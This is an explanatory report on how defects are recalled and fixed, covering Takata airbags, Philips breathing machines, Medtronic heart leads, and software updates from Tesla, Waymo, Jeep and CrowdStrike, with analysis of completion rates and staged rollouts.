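Honda's early recalls were left unfinished, even though they were small enough that parts supply should not have been the main obstacle. *Takata Recall List*, compiled in late 2014, gives completion rates of 62.8% for the November 2008 recall, 64.9% for June 2009 and 63.1% for February 2010. Honda later counted 313,000 cars from its 2008 to 2011 recalls whose inflators had never been replaced, after 14 to 16 years on the road. In January 2015 a driver in Houston died in one of the cars recalled in 2011.

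The national recalls started with too few replacement parts. In *Takata Recall Update*, Mays (2015) reported from a public meeting that dealers had replaced 22.5% of the 23.4 million recalled inflators, or about 5.3 million, by 9 October 2015, and that NHTSA did not expect enough replacements to be available within six months. An inflator for one model does not fit another, so engineers had to develop and test a replacement for each. Takata bought inflators from three competitors, which supplied 70% of those in the repair kits it shipped in October 2015.

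Some owners received a new inflator of the same faulty type. NHTSA officials defended this, saying that a new inflator would take years to degrade, which gave engineers time to find a lasting replacement. These owners would have to return to the dealer for that replacement, and the head of the agency conceded that the arrangement was "a recipe for confusion".

In November 2015 NHTSA took control of the order of repairs. It eventually sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups by risk, with the oldest cars in the hottest and most humid places first. The defect worsens with age, so a newer car in Minnesota can wait more safely than an old one in Florida. Repairs in the first three groups were supposed to be finished by the end of 2017, but according to NHTSA none of the 12 automakers involved met that deadline.

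NHTSA counted 11.4 million repaired airbags by October 2016, and Axios (2020) reported 36 million by January 2020. Over those years the recall grew from 23.4 million inflators to about 67 million, so the completion rate could fall even when dealers were repairing airbags faster.

Once parts were available, the difficulty was finding owners. John Buretta, the independent monitor appointed under the settlement between NHTSA and Takata, found in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) that campaigns without wide outreach typically levelled off at about 60% completion. Owners who are easy to reach come in first. Among the remaining cars, especially older ones, the registration data were wrong about half the time, and 20 to 30% of ownership records changed in a single year.

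A car's age affects whether it gets repaired more than anything else does. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a completion rate of around 87% for cars up to three years old, and the rate falls as cars age. Owners of new cars go back to a franchised dealer for servicing, and the dealer has their address. Later owners often use an independent garage, and the maker may not know who they are. Takata's inflators therefore become dangerous at about the age when the cars' owners become hard to find. The cars still unrepaired in 2020 had an average model year of 2007.

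Some owners receive recall letters but don't act on them. When one carmaker sent people to knock on doors, 29% of the owners they asked had not understood that the repair was urgent, 28% did not use dealers, and 14% could not do without the car. The remaining 29% had cars that no longer ran, so not every unrepaired car is dangerous. A wireless update avoids a workshop visit but can fix only software.

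### What brought more cars in

Buretta's team and the carmakers tried many things besides letters from the manufacturer:

- In the first door-to-door pilot, in Houston, 85% of the owners whom the visitors managed to speak to booked a repair. Mechanics who came to the owner's home or workplace did 75% of the repairs that resulted from the team's visits.
- Letters carrying the logo of a state's motor vehicle department roughly doubled or tripled the rate of repairs in several states.
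- When one carmaker used insurers' address records, 13 to 20% of owners responded to each mailing, compared with less than 2% when it used registration data.
- Repairs of 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018, according to NHTSA.

Most of these were not controlled experiments. Owners whom an insurer can identify may be more careful than other owners, and Buretta was judging a programme he had helped to design. The 85% also leaves out everyone who was not at home. But repairs rose in one place after another soon after the official letters went out, and the effect of a local mailing typically faded after about four weeks, as one would expect if the letters caused the increase.

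The overall result was good for cars of this age. By December 2020 the completion rate for the first ten priority groups was 79%, and carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for some 50 million inflators. More than 11 million remained outstanding.

Letters may not be enough to get the last few per cent of recalled airbags replaced. Claims Journal (2022) reported that before one fatal crash in 2022, Ford had sent more than a hundred notices to the owner's home, along with text messages and a visitor. Ford put its completion rate at 97%. The same rate across all 67 million airbags would leave about two million unreplaced. *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (Claims Journal, 2022) reports that Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of an Accord that later crashed in Kentucky.

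### The cars that remain

The vehicle-history company CARFAX counted more than 4.8 million vehicles on American roads that still have a defective inflator, down from 6 million two years earlier (DealershipGuy News, *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*). NHTSA knew of seven US deaths in October 2015 and has since confirmed 21 more, so it has confirmed three quarters of the 28 deaths after the national recalls began. Claims Journal (2024) reported that NHTSA confirmed the latest death in September 2024, from a crash in Alabama six years earlier.

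NHTSA cannot force an owner to have a car repaired. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked the states to require the repair before an owner can renew a registration or transfer ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). The requirement would apply when a car changes hands, which is when makers tend to lose track of it. It would not affect cars whose owners don't register them.

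All 28 deaths involved inflators without a drying agent. In 2020 NHTSA decided against a general recall of inflators that contain one. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Opts Not to Recall Takata Air Bag Inflators* reported that tests had suggested most of these would last at least 25 years, but some might fail after 14 to 23 years in South Florida's heat. The carmakers' testing group planned to keep monitoring inflators in use.

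The monitoring led to a recall before anyone was hurt. In November 2026 Honda recalled 810,592 cars from 2012 and 2013 that had been sold or registered in hot, humid parts of the United States, and Toyota recalled 790,000 vehicles worldwide. Neither company knew of any ruptures in these vehicles, but both acted on signs of degradation and on simulations of how the propellant ages, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). When a fault develops slowly, engineers who know what to look for can examine the oldest parts and replace the others before they fail. Owners still have to wait for the repair. Honda will send its first letters on 18 December, and Toyota expects to have replacement inflators by early 2027.

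## Two medical devices: Philips breathing machines and Medtronic heart leads

Some patients cannot stop using a faulty medical device as easily as a driver can park a car with a faulty airbag. A patient who cannot breathe unaided depends on a ventilator even if it is faulty, and a patient with a faulty wire in the heart needs surgery to remove it. Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, recalled about 15 million breathing machines in June 2021. Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis heart leads in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them.

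### Foam in the air path

Most of the Philips machines treat sleep apnoea, a condition in which the throat repeatedly closes during sleep. These machines blow air through a mask to hold the throat open. The recall also covered ventilators, which do some or all of a patient's breathing. Philips had lined the machines with polyester-based polyurethane foam to reduce noise. Heat and moisture break the foam's long molecules, making it brittle and crumbly. The user may then inhale or swallow black particles, or breathe in chemicals from the foam, according to the FDA (2024).

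Between August and November 2021 an FDA investigator went through the company's files at its plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania. The inspection record, FDA (2021), lists the investigator's observations, which are not the agency's final judgement on whether the company broke the law. It gives this sequence of events:

| Date | What Philips Respironics learned or did |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Asked its foam supplier about degradation after complaints about Trilogy ventilators |
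| November 2015 | Learned that another Philips company was replacing the ventilators' air inlet parts as maintenance |
| August 2016 | A laboratory found that the foam stood up badly to heat and humidity; the supplier confirmed the problem |
| April to June 2018 | Opened and closed an inquiry limited to the ventilators |
| August 2018 | Decided to keep the foam in the ventilators |
| June 2019 | Opened a formal inquiry that also covered sleep apnoea machines |
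| January 2020 | Senior managers discussed the problem |
| July 2020 | Its own risk assessment found that chemicals from degraded foam might cause cancer and mutations |
| December 2020 and January 2021 | Tests found that degraded foam could damage cells and cause mutations |
| April 2021 | Told the FDA that it intended to act |

Philips had confirmed 110 complaints about crumbling foam from 2014 to 2017 and 1,254 by April 2021. Nobody knows how many came earlier. A search of all complaints since 2008 for words such as "particles", "airway" and "black" found more than 222,000, but many complaints about a breathing machine would contain those words for other reasons. The 1,254 confirmed complaints amount to one for every 12,000 machines, which is a weak signal, but users could not see the foam, so most of the damage would have gone unnoticed.

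In 2018 Philips judged that the foam was unlikely to harm ventilator patients, because mucus and the tiny hairs lining the airway would clear out the particles. That reasoning fits a healthy person, but many people on ventilators have damaged lungs, and some breathe through an opening in the neck, which bypasses the upper airway. Philips also assumed that a filter or humidifier would stop particles, although the ventilators could run without either.

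April 2018 is a reasonable date for when Philips had good evidence of a dangerous defect, because by then it had written to its supplier that disintegrated foam had entered patients' air pathways. Counted from that date, the decision delay was a little over three years. The Australian regulator, the TGA, alleges in the *Concise Statement* (2025) for its court case that Philips Respironics knew or should have known of the danger by June 2019. In July 2020 the company's own assessors judged the toxic risks from degraded foam to be "of concern", nine months before Philips told the FDA. The company had done no risk analysis in 2016, when a laboratory first found the foam breaking down.

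Whether the foam made anyone ill is still in dispute. Philips (2026) says that in 2021 it assumed the worst based on limited data. Later tests by five independent laboratories led it to expect no "appreciable harm" from the sleep apnoea machines, and it says further tests the FDA requested in 2023 confirmed this. Tests on the ventilators continue.

### How the FDA learns of device injuries

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. They have 30 calendar days, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes edited versions of these reports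 in its MAUDE database.

The deadlines start only when a company recognises an event as reportable. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to crumbling foam, none about an injury or death, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). Even those reports were easy to miss. When Philips searched MAUDE in early 2021 for foam problems in Trilogy ventilators, it found three reports, although at least 14 of the 17 complaints in its own 2018 inquiry had each led to a report.

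A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA within ten working days. Philips had changed the maintenance of its ventilators in June 2018 because of the foam, without telling the agency. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA later classified the change as a class I recall, the most serious category.

After Philips disclosed the problem publicly, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports by the end of September 2023, including 561 of deaths. Philips (2022) attributes the early rise in reports to its own announcements. These gave users with cancer, pneumonia or asthma a reason to suspect the machine, but the same illnesses are common in people who have never used one.

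The 561 reported deaths are therefore not an estimate of how many people the foam killed. If one user in a hundred dies each year from any cause, five million users would have 50,000 deaths a year, and anyone could report one of them. Some deaths that the foam contributed to may also have gone unreported. To estimate how many deaths the foam caused, investigators would have to compare users of these machines with similar patients on other makes, as they did with users of Vioxx and other painkillers.

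### When stopping is also dangerous

Philips announced in September 2021 that it intended to finish repairs and replacements in about 12 months. Patients had few alternatives. The FDA added the product categories that include sleep apnoea machines to its shortage list that month and kept them there until July 2023.

Doctors and patients warned the agency that, for some people, stopping without an adequate alternative carried significant risks. The earlier formula for total harm leaves this out, because it assumes that people lose nothing when they give up a product. A rough estimate of the harm from taking a product away is

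harm from removal = users × (harm rate without the product − harm rate with the defective product) × time until a replacement arrives.

If the result is negative, removal helps. For someone who needs a ventilator to stay alive, the first rate is very high, and even a badly contaminated machine is better than none. For someone with mild sleep apnoea, a few months without treatment may do little damage. The same recall notice can therefore be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another. A similar problem arises when users are attached to a chatbot.

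The order in which patients get replacements also matters. In March 2022 the FDA told Philips that serving patients in order of registration might fail those at greatest risk, and the company began letting patients submit information to be considered for priority. That month the FDA also ordered Philips to notify everyone affected, because the company's earlier efforts to do so had been inadequate.

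The repairs introduced new faults. Some reworked sleep machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver another patient's prescription or no treatment. In some reworked ventilators, the new silicone foam could come loose and block the air inlet. Progress on the repairs was also hard to track. Philips's website counted 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits" until April 2023, when the FDA pointed out that the figure included kits the company had sent to its own repair centres. Far fewer machines had reached American patients.

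In April 2024 a federal court entered a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. The decree requires Philips Respironics to carry out an agreed plan of repairs, replacements and partial refunds. With limited exceptions, it also bars the company from selling new breathing machines in the United States until it meets manufacturing standards. The bar was still in force in May 2026. Nearly five years after the recall, Philips had not finished dealing with the ventilators, the machines patients can least do without.

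The financial disputes are further along. In October 2026 a Dutch court rejected shareholders' demand for an inquiry into how executives had handled the recall (Reuters, *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall*, 2026). In November Philips announced an agreement in principle to settle with the US Justice Department for €288 million (Darroch, *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, 2026).

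### What auditors found at the FDA

After the Philips case, two senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FDA handles device recalls, according to ProPublica. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024. Manufacturers started all of them voluntarily and had found the problem themselves in 96% of cases. The FDA can order a recall, but the procedure is slow and the agency has not used it since 1992.

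FDA officials told the auditors that they receive two to four million reports of device problems a year. They lack the staff to supervise recalls properly, and often don't read companies' progress reports or visit customers to check that a recall has worked. A hiring freeze in 2025 stopped them from filling three new posts. The agency aims to close a recall within three months of the maker declaring the work complete, but it missed that target for 74% of the recalls it had closed. These delays don't necessarily leave patients with unsafe devices, since the maker may have finished the repairs. The skipped checks are more worrying, because without them the FDA has to rely on the maker's own account of whether the recall worked.

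The agency also has no power to make a company change its voluntary recall plan, for instance to include letters to patients as well as doctors. GAO recommended that the health department work out how many staff the FDA needs and whether the agency should have that power. The department accepted the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

### Wires that broke inside the heart

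An implantable defibrillator is a small generator under the skin, connected to the heart by a wire called a lead. The lead senses the heartbeat and carries an electric shock to the heart if the rhythm becomes deadly. When a conductor inside the lead breaks, the device can detect the resulting electrical noise as a deadly rhythm and give the patient painful shocks while they are conscious. A broken lead can also fail to deliver a needed shock.

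Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator lead was popular because it was thinner than earlier leads, and it became the company's best-selling model. The cardiologist William Maisel told a Senate committee that the FDA had approved it in 2004 without any clinical data from humans (Maisel (2009), in *Protecting Patients from Defective Medical Devices*). He also testified that Medtronic began receiving reports of fractures within months of the American launch.

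Doctors at the Minneapolis Heart Institute helped raise the alarm. In *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead*, they compared 583 Fidelis leads they had implanted from September 2004 to February 2007 with 285 of Medtronic's older Quattro leads. The Fidelis leads failed sooner, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 times. Fidelis leads failed in six patients after 4 to 23 months, and five of those patients received multiple false shocks.

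Six failures is a small number, but the hospital knew how many leads of each type it had implanted and when. MAUDE already contained reports on 679 Fidelis leads but did not show how many were in use or how often other leads failed. The campaign group Public Citizen counted 152 injury reports in the first two months of 2007, up from 27 a year earlier (Public Citizen's *Letter Urging an Investigation of Medtronic Defibrillator Recall*). It acknowledged that reports had risen partly because the leads had been in patients longer.

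If the Minneapolis comparison counts as good evidence, it took about two and a half years from the launch to recognize the defect, and Medtronic took up to eight months more to decide to suspend sales. At the average rate of sale, doctors would have implanted roughly 58,000 leads in eight months. Medtronic could have suspended sales earlier with little harm to patients, since its older lead was available.

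On 15 October 2007 Medtronic told doctors to stop implanting Fidelis leads and withdrew unused stock, according to NEJM Clinician's *ICD Lead Recall Frightens Patients, Physicians Alike* (2007). This ended new implants almost at once, but the leads already in patients stayed in use, as downloaded copies of an AI model can after its developer stops distributing it. One of Maisel's patients, Sidney Engler, had received his lead in February 2006. Ten months after the recall, it broke as he pulled his shirt over his head, and he had a cardiac arrest, which he survived.

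### Removing a lead or leaving it

The failure rate of Fidelis leads looked low at first. *Recalled ICD Leads* (DiMarco) summarises a Canadian survey in which 80 of 6,181 leads, or 1.3%, had failed after an average of 21 months. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* (Bracke and van Gelder, 2015) reports five-year failure rates of 9.1% in Medtronic's monitoring data and 16.8% in another Canadian group. At those rates, about 24,000 to 45,000 of 268,000 leads would have failed within five years, though the actual number would be somewhat lower because some patients died of other causes first.

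Most failures were not fatal. Medtronic linked the lead to 13 deaths, according to a March 2009 New York Times headline quoted on the doctor's blog Dr. Wes (2009). A later study at several hospitals found no association between lead failure and death or serious injury, though about half of the patients whose leads fractured had painful false shocks, according to Medical Xpress' *Recalled ICD leads fail in women, youths most often* (2011).

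Bracke and van Gelder explain why the risk of death is low. About 3% of the leads fail each year, and only 2 to 3% of patients a year would die without a working defibrillator. Even if every failed lead went unnoticed for a full year, at most 0.09% of patients would die as a result (0.03 × 0.03). In practice, doctors find many failures at check-ups or after a false shock and replace the lead.

Removing a lead surgically is riskier than keeping it. Scar tissue grows around the lead, and surgeons often need lasers or other powered tools to free it. In one Canadian study, 8.1% of patients had major complications when surgeons removed a Fidelis lead, and one died. An experienced American centre had one death in 308 removals, about 0.3%. That rate is rough because it rests on a single death, but it is more than three times the yearly risk from keeping the lead. Patients who still need a defibrillator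 must also get a new lead, which can cause infection and other complications.

Doctors had an earlier warning from the Accufix, a pacemaker lead made by Telectronics. Its retention wire proved liable to break, and the medical response to this defect caused more deaths than the wire did.

Bracke and van Gelder therefore advise against removing a lead only because it was recalled. They see a better opportunity when the generator's battery runs down, since the patient needs an operation anyway and the surgeon can add a reliable lead and leave the old one in place, disconnected. The case for replacement is stronger for patients who often need shocks or whose hearts depend on the device for every beat, and weaker for elderly patients, who have fewer years in which the lead might fail.

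For patients who kept the lead, new software could reduce the harm without surgery, though the wire remained as fragile as before. Doctors switched on an alert for early signs of a fracture and set the defibrillator to wait longer before giving a shock. In one study of these measures, the share of patients with broken leads who received false shocks fell from 69% to 17%, and the average number of shocks in a cluster fell from 13 to three.

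## Over-the-air updates: Tesla, Waymo, Jeep and CrowdStrike

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent beta 10.3, a test version of its driver-assistance software, to owners in an early-access programme. The next morning, owners began reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, Tesla turned off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both.

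By that evening engineers had found the cause. Two chips could lose contact when the car woke from a standby mode, and the software then misread the speeds of other vehicles. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning and decided on a formal recall on Tuesday. By Friday all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had the correction, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It planned to post the legally required letters to owners on 28 December, two months after fixing nearly every car.

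The fault was easy to recognise because it was obvious to drivers and started the morning after an update. The same symptom is harder to interpret when it comes and goes. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. It gathered reports on about 25,900 cars, none involving a crash or an injury, and closed the investigation without Tesla taking any action.

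Tesla's stopgap carried its own risk, since a car without emergency braking is less safe when a collision really is about to happen. That risk was probably acceptable for a day or so, but it would have been harder to justify if the engineers had needed months to find the cause.

### Two million cars with Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's alerts and checks might not stop drivers from misusing it.

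NHTSA analysed crashes dating back to early 2018. It opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles, and moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December 2023 and planned to start sending out the new software a week later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). By the end of March 2024, 90% of the cars had it.

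If good evidence first existed in June 2022, the recognition delay was more than four years and the decision delay was 18 months. Tesla would dispute that date. It never accepted the agency's analysis, and it agreed to the recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

The defect was hard to recognise because each crash, on its own, looked like the fault of an inattentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how investigators looked for a pattern in 956 crashes up to August 2023. They set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla had hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes. In another 145, the car had left a slippery road, and in the other 111, the driver seemed to have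 switched off the automatic steering without realising it.

In 109 of the collisions with something ahead, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, it was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 110 kilometres an hour to travel about 150 metres. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks for attention. Other carmakers' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched off, which can discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that combining weak checks with a capable system led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

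The cars' internet connection was more useful for fixing them than for finding these crashes. For the most part, Tesla received data only from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and only if the antenna survived and the car had a mobile signal. Airbags go off in 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla had not learned of through its data link.

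NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also tested cars with the camera obscured and found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

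Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall do not by themselves show that the remedy failed. That is between four and five a month, compared with about 17 a month in the year or so to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds. This would be a large improvement if the two counts were comparable, but many cars received the update partway through the later period, and investigators had less time to collect reports for it. The test of the warnings is more troubling because it does not depend on crash reports. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion.

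### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, owns the cars its software drives, so it can update them without waiting for anyone to accept. Its December 2025 recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children may be crossing the road.

The fault came from a feature meant to be considerate. Waymo's software is supposed to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and move off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what followed:

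| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | First known case of a car driving on too early |
| October | Engineers notice more such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 cars receive the fix, in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to call it a recall |

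The last car was repaired eight weeks after the first known case, and no car hit anyone because of the fault. Media reports had also reached NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October.

The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by early December, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five of them came after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. Waymo did not finish the rollout until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that cannot explain the later cases. By mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, the latest on 12 January, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

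The violation on 12 January resulted from human error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reports that the empty taxi first stopped for the bus correctly. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update had corrected one cause of the violation, but it did not prevent mistakes by remote assistants.

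Five other vehicles passed the bus at that stop, so ordinary drivers commit this offence too. Waymo's safety board looked at figures on human drivers before it decided on the recall. Those figures help in judging whether the taxis are more dangerous than the cars around them, but not whether the fix worked.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy for school bus violations had worked. Most of the recorded incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has not received a citation over a school bus since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Later changes may have fixed the problem, but schools were closed for part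 of that time and police do not see every violation.

Waymo could also have protected the children by keeping its cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off while it worked on the software. The Austin school district asked it to do this, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it would. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company has been more cautious since. When its cars misjudged construction zones in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had found the causes. Such a restriction works even before anyone understands the fault. Waymo also gave the whole fleet an interim remedy after finding that cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records.

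### Completion rates and whether the fix works

Tesla repairs some defects wirelessly and others in workshops, so the two methods can be compared within one company. The figures below come from its filing on beta 10.3 and from its quarterly reports on Autopilot (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)), power steering (*Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026)), bonnet latches (*Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026)), airbags that may tear (*Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026)) and trim panels that may come off (*Recall Quarterly Report 25V170* (2026)).

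| Tesla recall | Cars | Repair | Completed | Counted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 10.3 | 11,704 | Wireless | 99.9% | Six days after the faulty release |
| Power steering | 376,241 | Wireless | 99.9% | March 2026, after five quarters |
| Bonnet latch warning | 1,849,638 | Wireless | 99.3% | June 2026, after eight quarters |
| Autopilot | 2,031,220 | Wireless | 98.8% | December 2025, after eight quarters |
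| Airbag | 487 | Workshop | 75% | June 2026, after six quarters |
| Trim panel | 46,096 | Workshop | 46% | March 2026, after three quarters |

NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls, because vehicles differ in age and some repairs must wait for parts. This would matter if the gap between wireless and physical repairs were a few percentage points, but it is far wider, and wireless repair is faster partly because it needs no spare parts. Even the best-organised letters and home visits in the Takata airbag recall left about a fifth of the priority cars unrepaired.

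The wireless rates may be slightly too low. Tesla has not removed any scrapped, stolen or exported cars from the Autopilot total, although the recall covers cars built as early as 2012. Some of the 23,728 cars without the update were probably scrapped years ago.

But a completion rate counts installations. When a dealer swaps a defective inflator for a sound one, the repair nearly always works, so counting repairs is a fair way to count safer cars. A software fix can reach every car and leave much of the danger in place. The share of the harm that remains is

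remaining harm = 1 − completion rate × effectiveness,

where effectiveness is the share of the harm that the fix prevents in a car that has it. A workshop repair that works perfectly but reaches 65% of cars leaves 35% of the harm. A wireless fix that reaches 99% of cars and prevents half the harm leaves slightly more than 50%.

Nobody has measured how effective most software recalls are. *Software Recall Statistics*, from the industry tracker AutoSoftToday, counts 232 software recalls in 2025 and reports that 13.4% of them, or about 31, reworked earlier fixes. That percentage is rough and leaves out fixes that failed unnoticed. Some remote fixes have succeeded. In June 2026, NHTSA closed its analysis of Tesla's power steering after the company addressed the problem remotely (Quartz, 2026).

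Frequent updates also make it harder for a regulator to know which version a car was running. During NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla told the agency that a newer system for detecting when glare had blinded the cameras might have affected three of nine incidents. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out the newer system or which cars had it. Tesla had also sent out updates related to the Autopilot problem without including them in the recall, and NHTSA wants to know why.

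### Jeep's update of October 2025

Over-the-air updates can deliver repairs within days, but they can deliver faults just as quickly. Over the weekend of 11 October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids lost drive power after their owners installed an over-the-air update. Ars Technica reported that the update was for the telematics and infotainment system, and that the cars failed while people were driving them, some at highway speed. Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, stopped the update and sent out a correction.

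Stopping an update helps only the owners who have not installed it. The others need a second update, and until it arrives their cars may lose power in traffic. The fault was also harder to notice than a failed installation, because an owner who updated the car in the driveway saw nothing wrong until a later trip.

### How one file stopped 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which many large organisations run on all their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file of new detection rules. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

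Falcon's program on each machine, the sensor, watches for suspicious behaviour. It runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that attackers cannot easily hide from it or turn it off. CrowdStrike updated it in two ways. New versions of the sensor's code went through long testing, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Rule files, which tell the existing code what to look for, went to everyone at once, because attackers change their methods from day to day. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, traces the crash through these steps:

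1. In February 2024 a new sensor version added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs talk to one another. The definition of the rule listed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. Tests missed the mismatch. They used rules that accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look at it. The rule files of March and April did the same and caused no trouble.
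3. One of the new rules of 19 July required a particular value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file, because it too assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
4. When the sensor applied the rule, it tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and reached into memory beyond the end of the list. If an ordinary program makes this error, Windows closes the program. In the kernel the same error stops the whole computer.
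5. Windows then restarted and loaded the sensor early in the start-up process. The sensor read the same file from the disk, and the computer crashed again.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been switched off or offline during those 78 minutes. It did little for those that had already crashed, because most crashed again before they could download the replacement. Some managed to download it after several restarts. For the rest, someone had to start the machine in a reduced mode that does not load the sensor, then delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type in a long recovery key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had also crashed.

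CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update. If half of the 8.5 million machines each took a technician 15 minutes to repair, the repairs took more than a million hours, or about 530 years of full-time work. Recalls of drugs and breathing machines also depend on owners responding, but here the fault had disabled the connection through which the fix would have come. Tesla could repair 11,687 cars remotely because their braking fault left the connection intact.

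If the crashes were spread evenly over the 78 minutes, about 109,000 machines went down each minute. Even if the company had withdrawn the update within ten minutes, more than a million would still have crashed.

### What a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout limits the damage a faulty update can do before anybody reacts. The company sends the update to a small share of users, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Testing the update on a few dozen of its own office computers would probably have revealed the fault. After the incident, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for rule files and let customers decide when to install them.

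Tesla had similarly tried its beta 10.3 on early-access customers first, so it reached fewer than 12,000 cars when the company's American fleet was many times larger.

Releasing updates in stages delays good ones as well as bad ones. Delaying new detection rules by an hour gives attackers another hour to use the method the rules were meant to stop. Waymo released its school-bus repair in stages over 12 days. Police issued the last of the 12 citations Waymo attributes to the original fault on 14 November, nine days after the repair began. Waymo could have updated the whole fleet on the first day, but that would have risked putting a new error into every car.

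How much a staged rollout catches depends on how often the fault shows itself. If a fault strikes a fraction *p* of the units during the trial, the chance that at least one of *n* trial units reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

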